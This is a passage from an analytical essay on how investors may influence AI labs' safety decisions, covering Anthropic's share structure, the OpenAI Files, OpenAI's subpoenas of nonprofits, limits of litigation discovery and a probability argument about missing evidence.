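- **Class F** is a single share, held by a company whose members are initially the seven founders, with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters.
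- **Class T** belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. It lets them elect and remove directors who will make up a majority of the board.
- **Class N** is mostly for strategic partners and has no votes except where the law requires them. It generally becomes Class A when its owner sells to an unaffiliated buyer.
- **Class E** is for employees other than the founders, who vote on a narrow set of issues.

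A partner with Class N shares could not outvote the founders however much it invested, and neither could all the public shareholders together, because the founders' 50.1 percent is a majority by itself. At OpenAI, by contrast, Microsoft's agreement could decide whether shareholders removed a director against the nonprofit's wishes.

The structure protects Anthropic from its investors mainly by giving power to its founders. According to thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which becomes the dominant body only when most of the founders have left. If fewer than three remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the founders' and employees' special shares without paying for them. thezvi also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Outsiders can't easily check this judgement about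 the Trust's members and habits.

Founders and employees also own shares, so barring outside investors from voting does not remove the financial motive. A founder who thinks a delay would halve the company's value has the same incentive to avoid it as a fund that holds the same stock. The trustees are the only people in this arrangement with power over the board and no money at stake, and others can overrule them.

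thezvi also sees the audience's effect on the document itself. In his reading, Anthropic tried to sound as much as possible like a normal company, played down the danger of AI, and played down how much it would pay for safety. If he is right, the prospect of new shareholders changed how the company talks about safety, though not necessarily what it does. Other accounts make the document sound less reassuring. The section on risks runs to about 94 pages, with a warning that damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure. Mint quotes a passage about AI evolving beyond the ability of "humans to understand and control". Lawyers add warnings to a prospectus to protect a company from lawsuits, so their number shows little about how much Anthropic's leaders worry.

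### The dropped promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it must have as its models become more dangerous. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

An investor might want to influence this sort of safety decision, since a pause could cost Anthropic's shareholders and suppliers billions of dollars. Anthropic was also raising money that month, in the funding round before the one in May. Google and Amazon could have discussed the change under their consultation rights if it counted as a significant business issue.

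None of the documents described above connects an investor with the change. Most are too old to do so, since the British decisions, the FTC report, the court papers and Amodei's message all date from 2024 or 2025. Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic two weeks before the new policy took effect, did not mention an investor. The prospectus came eight months afterwards, and the position thezvi reports from it is about competitors. He writes that Anthropic would not slow down alone because it thinks a slowdown has to cover the whole industry.

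Competition is therefore the better-supported explanation, but investors may still have had some influence. In his message about the Gulf, Amodei argued that Anthropic needed enormous amounts of capital to stay at the frontier. It probably also needs to stay at the frontier to raise that capital, since investors would be unlikely to give so much money to a lab that had fallen behind. A company that fears losing its place to a rival may partly fear losing its backers, and it could change a safety policy for that reason without any investor asking.

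## The OpenAI Files and other document collections

An outsider who wants to learn about Anthropic's investors has to find and read regulators' decisions, court papers and a share prospectus. There are far more documents about OpenAI, but watchdog groups, journalists and bloggers have gathered many of them into collections.

Besides saving time, a collection can reveal changes that are easy to miss in a single document. In March 2019 OpenAI wrote that it had designed its capped-profit company to put its mission "ahead of generating returns for investors". In December 2024 it planned a public benefit corporation, which would have to balance the interests of shareholders, other stakeholders and the public. *The OpenAI Files* (2025), a website critical of the company, prints the two passages side by side. Together they show OpenAI moving from putting its mission ahead of investors' interests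 to planning to balance the two.

The comparison does not show why OpenAI changed its position or whether any model got less testing as a result. Readers also rarely learn what a compiler found but left out.

### The OpenAI Files

Tyler Johnston is the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. He collected public information about OpenAI for about a year and spent the last month of it on a report, according to The Verge's *The 'OpenAI Files' will help you understand how Sam Altman's company works* (2025). The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, another watchdog, published the report as the OpenAI Files on 18 June 2025. It has more than 50 pages and 10,000 words. It draws on over 200 sources, according to the Tech Oversight Project's press release, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest*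 (2025).

The OpenAI Files cover four subjects: the restructuring, Altman's integrity, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest. Most of the material was not leaked, although The Decoder's *New platform calls for more transparency in OpenAI's AI development* (2025) described it as a compilation of "internal documents". The Verge listed corporate disclosures, legal complaints, open letters and press reports as sources, and Nolan (2025), in *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, noted that news outlets had already reported much of it.

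The site drew partly on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees and others close to the company, according to Field (2025) in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. Readers cannot check those conversations as they can check a press report or a company filing. The compilers also made estimates. The Verge used the words "best guess" for both their picture of OpenAI's corporate structure and their list of Altman's investments, which included the energy company Helion and the payments company Stripe.

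Johnston told The Verge that this was "an archival project" and that readers should draw their own conclusions, but the site called the restructuring "the final unmasking" of the company and proposed reforms. In the press release, the Tech Oversight Project's director, Sacha Haworth, accused OpenAI's leaders of "putting lives at risk". This doesn't make the sources less reliable, but people building a case against OpenAI had little reason to look for times when an investor wanted something and didn't get it.

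Neither watchdog exists only to criticise OpenAI. When it launched, the Midas Project said it would use public advocacy to push AI companies towards stronger self-governance. Its first major campaign urged Cognition, a coding-agent startup, to publish a safety policy. The compilers said they had complete editorial independence and had received no support from Musk, xAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft or any other competitor of OpenAI. The statement rules out the most obvious conflicts but does not identify who paid for the work. Johnston has said that the Midas Project's tax form shows it took in less than $75,000 in the previous year.

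OpenAI gave no immediate answer to the Files. It declined to comment to The Verge and did not respond to Fortune, which published Nolan's article.

### What the Files claim about investors

The claims that bear on investors rest on very different kinds of source.

| Claim in the Files | Kind of source | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI would remove the caps on investors' returns | OpenAI's own statements | Strong |
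| Investors pressed OpenAI to change its structure | Statements by OpenAI and SoftBank | Strong on profits, weaker on control |
| The nonprofit might lose power while seeming to keep control | The compilers' reading of an unfinished plan | An opinion, partly borne out |
| Safety promises gave way to "market forces" | Former employees and press reports | Good on commercial pressure, silent on particular investors |
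| Executives and directors stood to gain from OpenAI's success | Published reports and the compilers' estimates | Varies from one holding to the next |

The claim about the caps needed no investigation because OpenAI had announced in May 2025 that it would remove them, as Palazzolo and colleagues reported in The Information. After the October recapitalisation, Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* confirmed that they were gone.

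The OpenAI Files and Transformer both give the cap on investors' returns as 100 times the original investment. The Files describe this as a maximum, and Microsoft's cap appears to have been much lower, at about seven times its investment. Microsoft therefore stood to gain from the removal of the caps much sooner than it would have with a cap of 100 times.

When The OpenAI Files warned that the nonprofit would lose authority, the terms had not been settled. The nonprofit did lose some authority under the attorneys general's conditions, but less than the warning had suggested.

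The claim about market forces is the most relevant to safety. The evidence cited for it includes Jan Leike's post about "shiny products" and the New York Times report on the employees' open letter of June 2024. These sources are good evidence that OpenAI's staff saw commercial work crowding out safety work, but not that an investor caused it.

### Tracing one claim to its source

The boldest claim about investor influence in The OpenAI Files is that OpenAI "has admitted that it is making these changes to appease investors" who had made their funding conditional on them. The admission and the funding condition have separate sources.

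The admission comes from OpenAI's December 2024 announcement, which the compilers quote elsewhere on the site. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that investors wanted conventional equity, so the substance is right, but "appease" is the compilers' word. OpenAI presented the investors' wishes as a good reason to change, and it was defending its first plan, which it had dropped by the time the Files came out. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI's lawyers said that many potential investors had declined to invest, which offers some further support.

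The condition is easiest to verify in SoftBank's own announcement of 31 March 2025. Someone researching it that June could have cited the Files, Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025), which described tens of billions of dollars as contingent on a restructuring, and Garrison Lovely's article about the lawyers' letter. All three refer to the same term, and none of the writers was a party to it.

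In *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, Lovely wrote that SoftBank had the right to "claw back" $10 billion. This sounds as if SoftBank could demand the return of money it had already paid, but its announcement described a reduction in a later payment. (His figure is smaller than the full reduction, perhaps because he left out the co-investors' share.) An investor who can reduce a later payment has plenty of power, but OpenAI would not have had to repay billions of dollars.

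SoftBank's announcement also supports a narrower claim than the one in the Files. It fits the Files' phrase "allowing unlimited returns", but it contains no demand for a weaker nonprofit. The Files list both changes under the restructuring, which could lead a reader to think that investors had demanded both.

A quotation repeated in several places can also have only one source. The Files include a remark by Mira Murati, "I don't feel comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI," and credit The Atlantic. Nolan repeated it two days later in her article about the Files, also crediting The Atlantic. The only source in all three places is Karen Hao's reporting for The Atlantic. Murati's sworn statement that her concerns were "completely management related" is milder and is better evidence of what she thought. Many accounts of the India test likewise depend on one admission by Microsoft.

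### Collections built from the lawsuit

The OpenAI Files appeared about seven months before Microsoft's emails and texts became public, so the original version could not include the best evidence about OpenAI's largest investor. Collections built from the lawsuit include that evidence, but they contain only what the lawyers obtained and chose to file.

GeekWire's reporters read more than 200 documents from the case and wrote a continuous account of the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI. This is the most useful collection for following a negotiation, because readers often need the previous email to understand a short one. But readers depend on which quotations the reporters chose and how much the court had released when they wrote. For example, GeekWire's January 2026 account of the texts about OpenAI's new board needed correcting once the trial revealed the names.

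The Verge kept a running list of exhibits instead. This leaves more of the interpretation to the reader and makes it easier to find the original document. The exhibits appear in the order they were released, so a message from 2018 may come after one from 2023. The list is also limited by the judge's decisions about evidence, which kept most discussion of AI safety out of the trial.

Internal Tech Emails works on a smaller scale, publishing individual messages so that readers can see the original wording. Its headings can still mislead, as when one presented Kevin Scott's theory about Altman's dismissal as fact.

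Forum users have posted transcripts, such as the one of Ilya Sutskever's deposition, that include the questions as well as the answers. Sutskever's transcript shows how much of his memo was secondhand, whereas a short summary would probably mention only the accusations. But the published deposition consists of excerpts, and a plain-text copy may contain mistakes, so anyone relying on an exact phrase should check it against the court's file.

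These collections are better than the Files for establishing what one person told another, while the Files are more useful for comparing OpenAI's public promises over ten years. Most of the lawsuit collections overlap heavily, so finding the same email in all of them doesn't make it stronger evidence.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

The discovery process that exposed Microsoft's messages also let OpenAI demand documents from its critics. A subpoena is a legally binding demand for documents or testimony, and lawyers in a lawsuit can send one to people who are not part of it. OpenAI served two in early August 2025 on Encode, a small policy nonprofit, and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). On 19 August a process server brought two more to Johnston's home, one for him and one for the Midas Project. Field reported that by 20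 October at least seven nonprofits had disclosed receiving subpoenas. The Tech Oversight Project had not reported getting one.

Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company was defending itself against a lawsuit that Musk had brought for his own financial benefit. Encode had filed a brief in that case opposing the restructuring, and the other groups also seemed to oppose it, so Kwon thought Musk might be backing them. OpenAI attorney Ann O'Leary said the aim was to learn who funded the groups and whether their backers "hold direct equity stakes in competitors", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

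The question was reasonable, since readers of the Files would have wanted to know if a rival's owner had secretly paid for a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring. Calvin denied that Musk funded Encode, and Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) reported that OpenAI had offered little evidence for its suspicions.

The demands also extended far beyond Musk. OpenAI asked the Midas Project for all its funding sources, with dates and amounts, and for every document about OpenAI's governance or any change to it. thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, which examines the text, notes that it covered documents about any potential investment in OpenAI by a for-profit company. Johnston said OpenAI also wanted his communications with journalists, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. The company asked Encode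 for its communications about SB 53, the California law that protects some AI whistleblowers. Kwon replied that OpenAI had only commented on the law, not opposed it.

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field it was "really hard" to see how the groups' funding mattered to Musk's lawsuit. In August, a judge in the case had said the court was reconsidering its decision to allow this line of discovery after seeing how much OpenAI was asking for. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". Kwon defended the subpoenas as routine.

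Complying fully with the subpoena would have meant that the Files gave OpenAI notes of confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. Johnston's lawyers told him he did not have to hand over everything, and by October he had not done so. But insurers refused to sell him legal cover, in at least one case because of the dispute. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Former employees who know something about an investor may now be more reluctant to talk to a group that could receive a subpoena.

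There is no sign that an investor asked for any of this. OpenAI had its own reason to find out who was organising the opposition, because part of SoftBank's financing depended on completing the restructuring on time.

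## What the public record leaves out

OpenAI's subpoenas may discourage some former employees from talking, but most evidence about investors stays private for more ordinary reasons. Companies settle lawsuits, lawyers request only documents relevant to their claims, and executives often prefer to talk by phone. This causes selection bias, because the documents that become public differ systematically from those that do not.

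The gaps in the public record could make investor influence look weaker or stronger than it was. An executive who wants a lab to cut its testing has good reason not to put that in writing, so the published documents probably understate the most serious kinds of influence. But Musk's lawyers had no reason to publish an email in which OpenAI refused a request from Microsoft, or one in which Microsoft asked for more testing, so their selection may make Microsoft look more demanding than it was.

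### Disputes that end before a trial

In 2025 Musk's companies sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas over Apple's decision to build ChatGPT into its devices. Apple is OpenAI's business partner, not an investor, but a trial might have shown what it asked for in return for offering ChatGPT to iPhone users. On 14 September 2026 the companies permanently dropped their claims against Apple without disclosing the terms, according to TheWrap's *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*.

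OpenAI, still a defendant, asked to see the settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI, as Musk's lab xAI is now called. Law360's *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms* reported that the judge had the two companies give him a copy to read in private. The court then refused OpenAI's request because the settlement was not relevant to the remaining claims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*. The public has little chance of reading a settlement that is withheld from a defendant in the same lawsuit.

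George Priest and Benjamin Klein's 1984 paper *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* explains why cases that reach a verdict are unusual. Suppose a claim is worth $100 million and a trial would cost each side $10 million. If both sides think the plaintiff has a 70 percent chance of winning, the plaintiff expects to gain $60 million from a trial after costs, and the defendant expects to lose $80 million. Both would prefer any settlement between those figures to a trial. If the defendant instead thinks the plaintiff's chance is 45 percent, it expects to lose only $55 million, which is less than the plaintiff will accept, so they go to trial. With these figures, a trial happens only when the plaintiff's estimate of its chances is more than 20 percentage points higher than the defendant's.

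Disagreements that large are most likely when the evidence is ambiguous. An email that plainly proved the plaintiff's case would move both sides' estimates in the same direction, so the defendant would probably settle, and the email might never become public.

Priest and Klein's argument about which disputes reach trial works best when both sides care only about the money at stake, and they recognised that the pattern changes when one side has more to gain or lose than the other. Musk wanted Altman removed and the restructuring undone, and he owned a rival lab, so an ordinary payment was unlikely to satisfy him. Few other people have the motive and the money to sue a lab and its investor together and take the case to a verdict. Labs and their investors have little reason to sue each other because they usually want to keep doing business, so OpenAI would have been very unlikely to sue Microsoft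 if Microsoft had pushed it to launch a model early.

### Musk's own lab

At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked Musk whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk. Musk said it "creates some safety risk" and agreed that xAI suffered from that risk, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). He was conceding a general point about for-profit companies and did not describe any request from an xAI investor. But he had founded and controlled xAI, so he was in a better position to judge that risk than almost anyone.

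Outsiders know far less about how xAI's investors affect its safety decisions than about Microsoft and OpenAI, because xAI has not faced a comparable lawsuit. Judge Gonzalez Rogers let OpenAI present evidence about xAI's structure and its competition with OpenAI, but she would not allow "a mini-trial about xAI". After the trial began, she pointed out to the lawyers that Musk was building a company in "the exact same space" despite the risks he described. In the Texas case, xAI was the plaintiff and the dispute was about competition.

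Counting published documents would be a poor way to compare labs. OpenAI would look the most influenced by investors, mainly because Musk's lawsuit made its documents public. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab would look almost free of outside influence, but their parent companies can direct them through ordinary management, without a partnership agreement that could become public.

### The claim decides which papers matter

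Lawyers may request only company documents that are relevant to their claims and proportionate to the needs of the case. In early 2026 xAI asked the Texas court to add Jan Leike to the people whose files OpenAI had to search. His emails might show who decided how much computing power OpenAI's superalignment team received, and whether investors influenced the decision.

OpenAI called the request for Leike's papers a fishing expedition, and the court refused it, according to 9to5Mac's *xAI accused of destroying evidence in antitrust case against Apple and OpenAI*. The court found that the papers would be relevant "only minimally, if they are relevant at all", because Leike had not worked on Apple's use of ChatGPT. The ruling was reasonable in an antitrust case, but it kept private what may be one of the most useful sets of files on safety at OpenAI.

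Musk v. Altman came closer to the subject, but it was mainly about whether OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," Judge Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026).

She set out many of the limits in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). Musk's lawyers wanted Stuart Russell to give four opinions. She allowed three of them:

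- AI is a powerful and transformative technology.
- It presents substantial risks unless people invest in understanding and controlling it.
- Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the risks.

The judge excluded Russell's opinion that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody dealt with them adequately. At a hearing on 13 March, OpenAI's lawyer had objected to an estimate that AI carried a 1 to 3 percent risk of an existential disaster each year for ten years, or roughly 10 to 26 percent over the decade. The lawyer argued that jurors might worry about themselves and their families, Local News Matters reported. The judge found that the probabilities came from other people and that Russell did not adopt them.

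Russell's opinion about incentives comes closest to addressing investor influence. He supported it by pointing to the huge private investments in AI, but he was talking about the whole industry. The judge noted that he had offered no opinion on OpenAI's specific safety practices, so even without her limits he would not have explained the company's test records to the jury.

The judge also excluded social media posts from 17 May 2024 in which a former OpenAI executive explained why he had left. She did not name him, but the date and description fit Leike. The posts were hearsay, since Musk's side would have been relying on out-of-court statements by someone who was not there to answer questions. Musk's lawyers said they wanted the posts only to show that Musk had no reason to sue earlier, and she found them irrelevant to that. Courts in two lawsuits thus excluded evidence from the former head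 of OpenAI's safety research, both on sound legal grounds.

The judge's rulings kept documents out of the trial but did not make them secret. For example, she excluded OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, which includes conditions on safety oversight, but anyone can still read it.

### Exhibits, seals and legal advice

Even a relevant document usually becomes public only if somebody uses it. In *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026), Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave Musk and OpenAI 24 hours each to present their cases, and Microsoft eight. Any time Musk's lawyers spent on model testing left less time for his donations and the promises he said OpenAI had made. They also had to choose their exhibits from a list they submitted before the trial.

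The trial included hundreds of pieces of evidence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*. Companies in a case this size normally hand over far more, and most of it stays confidential.

Much of the testimony seems to have stayed private too. Three days after the verdict, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give its opponents in a group of copyright cases the depositions of Altman, Brockman and Nadella, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026). Those opponents probably wouldn't have needed an order if the full transcripts had been public. The unpublished parts may include questions about testing and release dates that neither side chose to file.

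Microsoft's lawyers also chose what to include. If Microsoft had urged OpenAI to slow down, publishing the message would have helped its reputation, but it would not have answered the claim that Microsoft helped to break a charitable trust, and the lawyers had only eight hours.

Sealing and redaction at least show that something is missing. Readers could see that names were blacked out in the texts about OpenAI's board, even if they guessed wrongly whose they were. The judge refused most of one set of sealing requests about Musk and let him redact a single sentence. She told the parties to negotiate over Microsoft's proprietary documents and gave them guidance. Musk's lawyers could fight for the release of paragraphs that helped them, but had little reason to argue over the others.

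Companies can also restrict what their opponents say about their answers in a lawsuit. In the Texas case, OpenAI asked xAI to admit or deny that its executives had used disappearing messages for matters relevant to the dispute. xAI first marked its answers for outside lawyers only, then marked its amended answers confidential, so OpenAI's lawyers had to describe them in general terms.

Legal privilege, which protects confidential exchanges with lawyers about legal advice, is harder for outsiders to notice. After Altman's return, the law firm WilmerHale investigated his dismissal. Its lawyers could presumably question people and read messages journalists had never seen, but OpenAI announced the results in a press release. Musk asked the judge to keep the investigation out of the trial, arguing in part that OpenAI had disclosed privileged material selectively. The judge let OpenAI's witnesses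 say that the company had consulted lawyers, but not that a prominent firm had investigated independently.

Attorney-client privilege may also cover the best evidence about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed the safety board's review. If OpenAI's legal department gave written advice on the question, the company could probably refuse to hand it over.

### Calls and disappearing messages

On a call in June 2017, Musk asked Nadella for a large amount of computing power for OpenAI. Outsiders know about the call because Musk emailed his colleagues afterwards that there was "a good chance they will do it". GeekWire found that Microsoft turned the request down and OpenAI went to Google instead. Musk's email alone would give a misleading idea of how Microsoft responded.

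Sworn testimony sometimes fills such gaps, but only when a lawyer asks the right question and the witness remembers the answer. Nadella said in his deposition that Bill Gates had wanted Microsoft to build its own AI instead of investing in OpenAI. During the crisis of November 2023, the executives used texts to arrange calls, as when Altman asked Nadella and Scott on the Tuesday morning, "can we talk soon?" The published texts may therefore leave out what the executives said by phone.

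Disappearing messages also remove written evidence. In a court filing of 2 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) accused xAI of systematically destroying documents by having its staff use Signal and XChat, which can delete messages automatically. XChat is the messaging service of Musk's company X. OpenAI relied on a sworn statement from xAI's former finance chief, who worked there from April to July 2025.

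He said he communicated with Musk about business only through the two services, and that Musk had set their messages to delete within a week. He had used email much less at xAI than at any other company in his 25-year career. He did not recall anyone telling him to preserve documents, although Musk and xAI were already suing OpenAI in California. He also said that "the more sensitive the information", the sooner executives' messages disappeared. If that is right, the messages that would interest an outsider most were the least likely to survive.

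He also said that John Hering, an xAI investor and close friend of Musk's, told him to use disappearing messages as soon as he was hired. This was a small instance of investor influence on how a lab communicated, though not, as far as anyone knows, on how it tested its models. It was unusual because disappearing messages would also help to hide other influence.

The former finance chief now works for OpenAI, which was using his statement against a competitor, so the statement warrants some caution. xAI denied OpenAI's request for an admission, saying it was not aware of any such messages. OpenAI replied that nobody could be aware of messages that had already vanished. The court had not ruled on the accusation when 9to5Mac first reported it. In May, 9to5Mac reported, the court ordered Musk to hand over emails from Tesla and SpaceX and his other text and XChat accounts by 3 June, but that order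 could not recover deleted messages.

Courts have also raised concerns about missing messages in cases involving Musk. OpenAI's lawyers quoted a Delaware judge who found in 2022 that people close to him had probably let relevant Signal messages delete themselves. They also quoted a September 2025 ruling in Musk v. Altman itself that "something has likely gone significantly wrong" with the text messages Musk handed over. Musk was OpenAI's main early donor, so these gaps may limit what outsiders can learn about how he treated it. OpenAI should still have its own copies of ordinary texts, but Signal's disappearing messages are deleted from both phones.

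The problem extends beyond Musk's companies. Google, which owns part of Anthropic, also failed to preserve internal communications, and a federal judge called this "deeply troubling" in the company's dispute with Epic Games, a video game maker. A US company generally has to preserve its messages once it expects a lawsuit. Before then it can usually delete them routinely, and an investor discussing an ordinary launch with a lab may have no reason to expect a lawsuit.

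### Secrecy terms and unspoken wishes

Investment contracts usually require both sides to keep their terms confidential. SoftBank's 2025 condition became public because SoftBank, a publicly traded company, announced it. A private venture capital fund could attach a similar condition without disclosing it. OpenAI's other investors may have asked for less than SoftBank, or they may have had no duty to announce what they asked for.

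Secrecy terms also bind the people who might reveal such a condition. OpenAI once backed its confidentiality agreements with the threat of lost equity. Regulators can demand the contracts, but they often redact the most interesting parts before publishing, as Britain's regulator did with Google's consultation rights.

Some influence leaves no documents because a lab guesses what its investor wants. In January 2023 Altman asked Nadella whether he had a preference about when to start charging for ChatGPT, but after a few more years of working together he might have guessed the answer without asking.

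Suppose Alder, the fictional lab, knows that its investor Brightwater dislikes delays. The safety team thinks a new model needs eight weeks of testing but expects managers to refuse, so it requests four, and they agree. Alder's minutes would then show that the safety team asked for four weeks and got them. Nobody applied pressure or cut the test, and a lawyer reading the minutes would find nothing wrong.

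An outsider could detect this only by comparing many decisions. If Alder tested its models for an average of eight weeks in most years but only four in the months before Brightwater decided whether to invest again, the pattern would suggest that Alder was anticipating Brightwater's wishes, even if no message mentioned them. It would not be conclusive, since Alder might have released smaller and safer models in those months. Labs rarely publish enough about their test schedules for anyone to make this comparison.

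### Lessons from the tobacco papers

Researchers who study the tobacco industry have dealt with most of these problems. For about forty years cigarette companies defeated almost every smoker who sued them, and many of their most damaging papers stayed private. In 1994 Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, received thousands of pages that a paralegal had copied from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. Lawsuits by US states then forced the companies to hand over millions more, and the 1998 settlements required them to put the documents on public websites. Someone who judged the companies in 1990 by what had come out in court would have badly underestimated what they knew about nicotine and cancer.

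*The Cigarette Papers* (Glantz et al., 1996) describes how lawyers for the tobacco company Brown & Williamson helped manage its scientific research, partly so that the company could claim privilege and keep the results out of court. An AI lab could protect its safety reviews in a similar way by putting lawyers in charge of them, although there is no published evidence that any lab has done so.

*Tobacco Industry Documents* (Ruth Malone and Edith Balbach, 2000) explains that the industry's document collections were enormous and hard to search, and often lacked the context needed to explain a particular memo. Researchers responded by recording how they had searched, following names and dates from one file to another, and comparing what they found with newspapers, interviews and public records. These methods suit the OpenAI papers too. By comparing the texts about board candidates with later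 appointments, for example, outsiders could see that Nadella had suggested someone who eventually joined the board.

In Minnesota, a judge found that tobacco companies had misused legal privilege, and they had to release about 39,000 documents they had been withholding. In Australia, a judge threw out British American Tobacco's defence in 2002 after concluding that the company had destroyed papers, but an appeals court overturned the decision.

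The tobacco lawsuits had two advantages that Musk v. Altman lacked. They were about the harm smoking did to health, so the lawyers were looking for the same documents health researchers wanted. The states that sued could also make publication a condition of settling, because they represented the public. Musk and OpenAI are private litigants with their own secrets, and they are negotiating in a confidential mediation.

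### How much the absence of a document proves

Nobody has published a document in which an investor tells a lab to weaken its safety work. How reassuring this is depends on how likely such influence would be to become public if it had happened. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates of how common such influence is.

In a hypothetical set of 200 safety decisions at AI labs, an investor improperly influenced 100 and had no effect on the other 100. Before looking at any documents, an outsider would therefore give each decision a 50 percent chance of having been influenced. In this example, the decisions without influence never produce a document that wrongly suggests it.

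If investors influenced 100 of 200 decisions and documents reveal that influence one time in ten, 90 influenced decisions stay hidden. Outsiders also see no document showing influence for the 100 decisions investors didn't influence, so the chance that a decision without such a document was influenced is 90 in 190, or 47 percent. If documents reveal influence eight times in ten, only 20 influenced decisions stay hidden, and the chance falls to 20 in 120, or 17 percent.

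| How often influence surfaces | Influenced, no document | All decisions with no document | Chance of influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 time in 10 | 90 | 190 | 47% |
| 5 times in 10 | 50 | 150 | 33% |
| 8 times in 10 | 20 | 120 | 17% |

Finding nothing lowers the probability of investor influence, but when influence rarely surfaces, the outsider's estimate stays close to the initial 50 percent. The result also depends on the starting estimate, so someone who began at 80 percent would still put the chance at 44 percent after finding nothing in a search that detects influence eight times in ten when it exists.

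Suppose that executives write down half of their improper requests, companies keep four-fifths of those messages, lawyers search the right files half the time, and they publish half of what they find. Only one in ten improper requests would then become public, although no single step seems very unlikely. For eight in ten to become public, each of the four steps would have to succeed about 95 percent of the time.

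### The search of Microsoft's files

Microsoft's defenders can fairly argue that its case is different. Musk's lawyers had a strong motive, plenty of money and the legal power to demand documents. They obtained messages that Microsoft would surely have preferred to keep private, such as Scott's worry in early 2018 that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff". If Microsoft's executives wrote so freely about their partner, and the lawyers still produced no order to weaken safety, there may well have been none.

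This argument deserves considerable weight. The judge's limits do not explain the absence, because she ruled that AI's potential risks were "directly related to Musk's theory of the case". An email from Nadella telling Altman to skip a test would have been one of the strongest exhibits for Musk's lawyers.

But Musk did not need such an email to win. He claimed that Microsoft's investments had helped OpenAI betray its duties, and that each investment had harmed him. His lawyers could pursue this claim by asking about money, contracts and what Microsoft knew of OpenAI's promises. They also conceded that David Schizer, their expert on nonprofits, would not testify about Microsoft's conduct towards OpenAI.

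Most of the people in the published messages were senior executives discussing deals, computing and the crisis over Altman. Any instruction to shorten a test might have passed between a Bing product manager and someone at OpenAI who prepared models for release. The published accounts of the exhibits contain very little from people at that level.

The GPT-4 test in India, which outsiders already know about, can be used to check the search. Musk's lawyers knew about the test, since Rosie Campbell testified about it for them. Yet press accounts of the exhibits describe no Microsoft email, meeting minutes or test plan concerning it. The lawyers may have had such papers and decided that her testimony was enough. Either way, the published files contain little about the one safety step that Microsoft is known to have skipped, which is reason to doubt that the search would have exposed others. A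 single case cannot show how often the search failed.

The answer therefore depends on the kind of influence. A written order from Microsoft's top executives between 2019 and 2023 would probably have surfaced, so the 17 percent in the example is a better guide, and someone who began with even odds would now have reason to think such an order unlikely. A hint during a call, a request between product teams or a guess by OpenAI's managers about what Microsoft wanted would have been much harder to find, so the 47 percent is closer for those.

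Nobody has publicly searched the files of SoftBank or OpenAI's venture capital investors with the same determination. If their influence had a 1 percent chance of surfacing, finding no document would lower an initial 50 percent probability that it existed to 49.7 percent.
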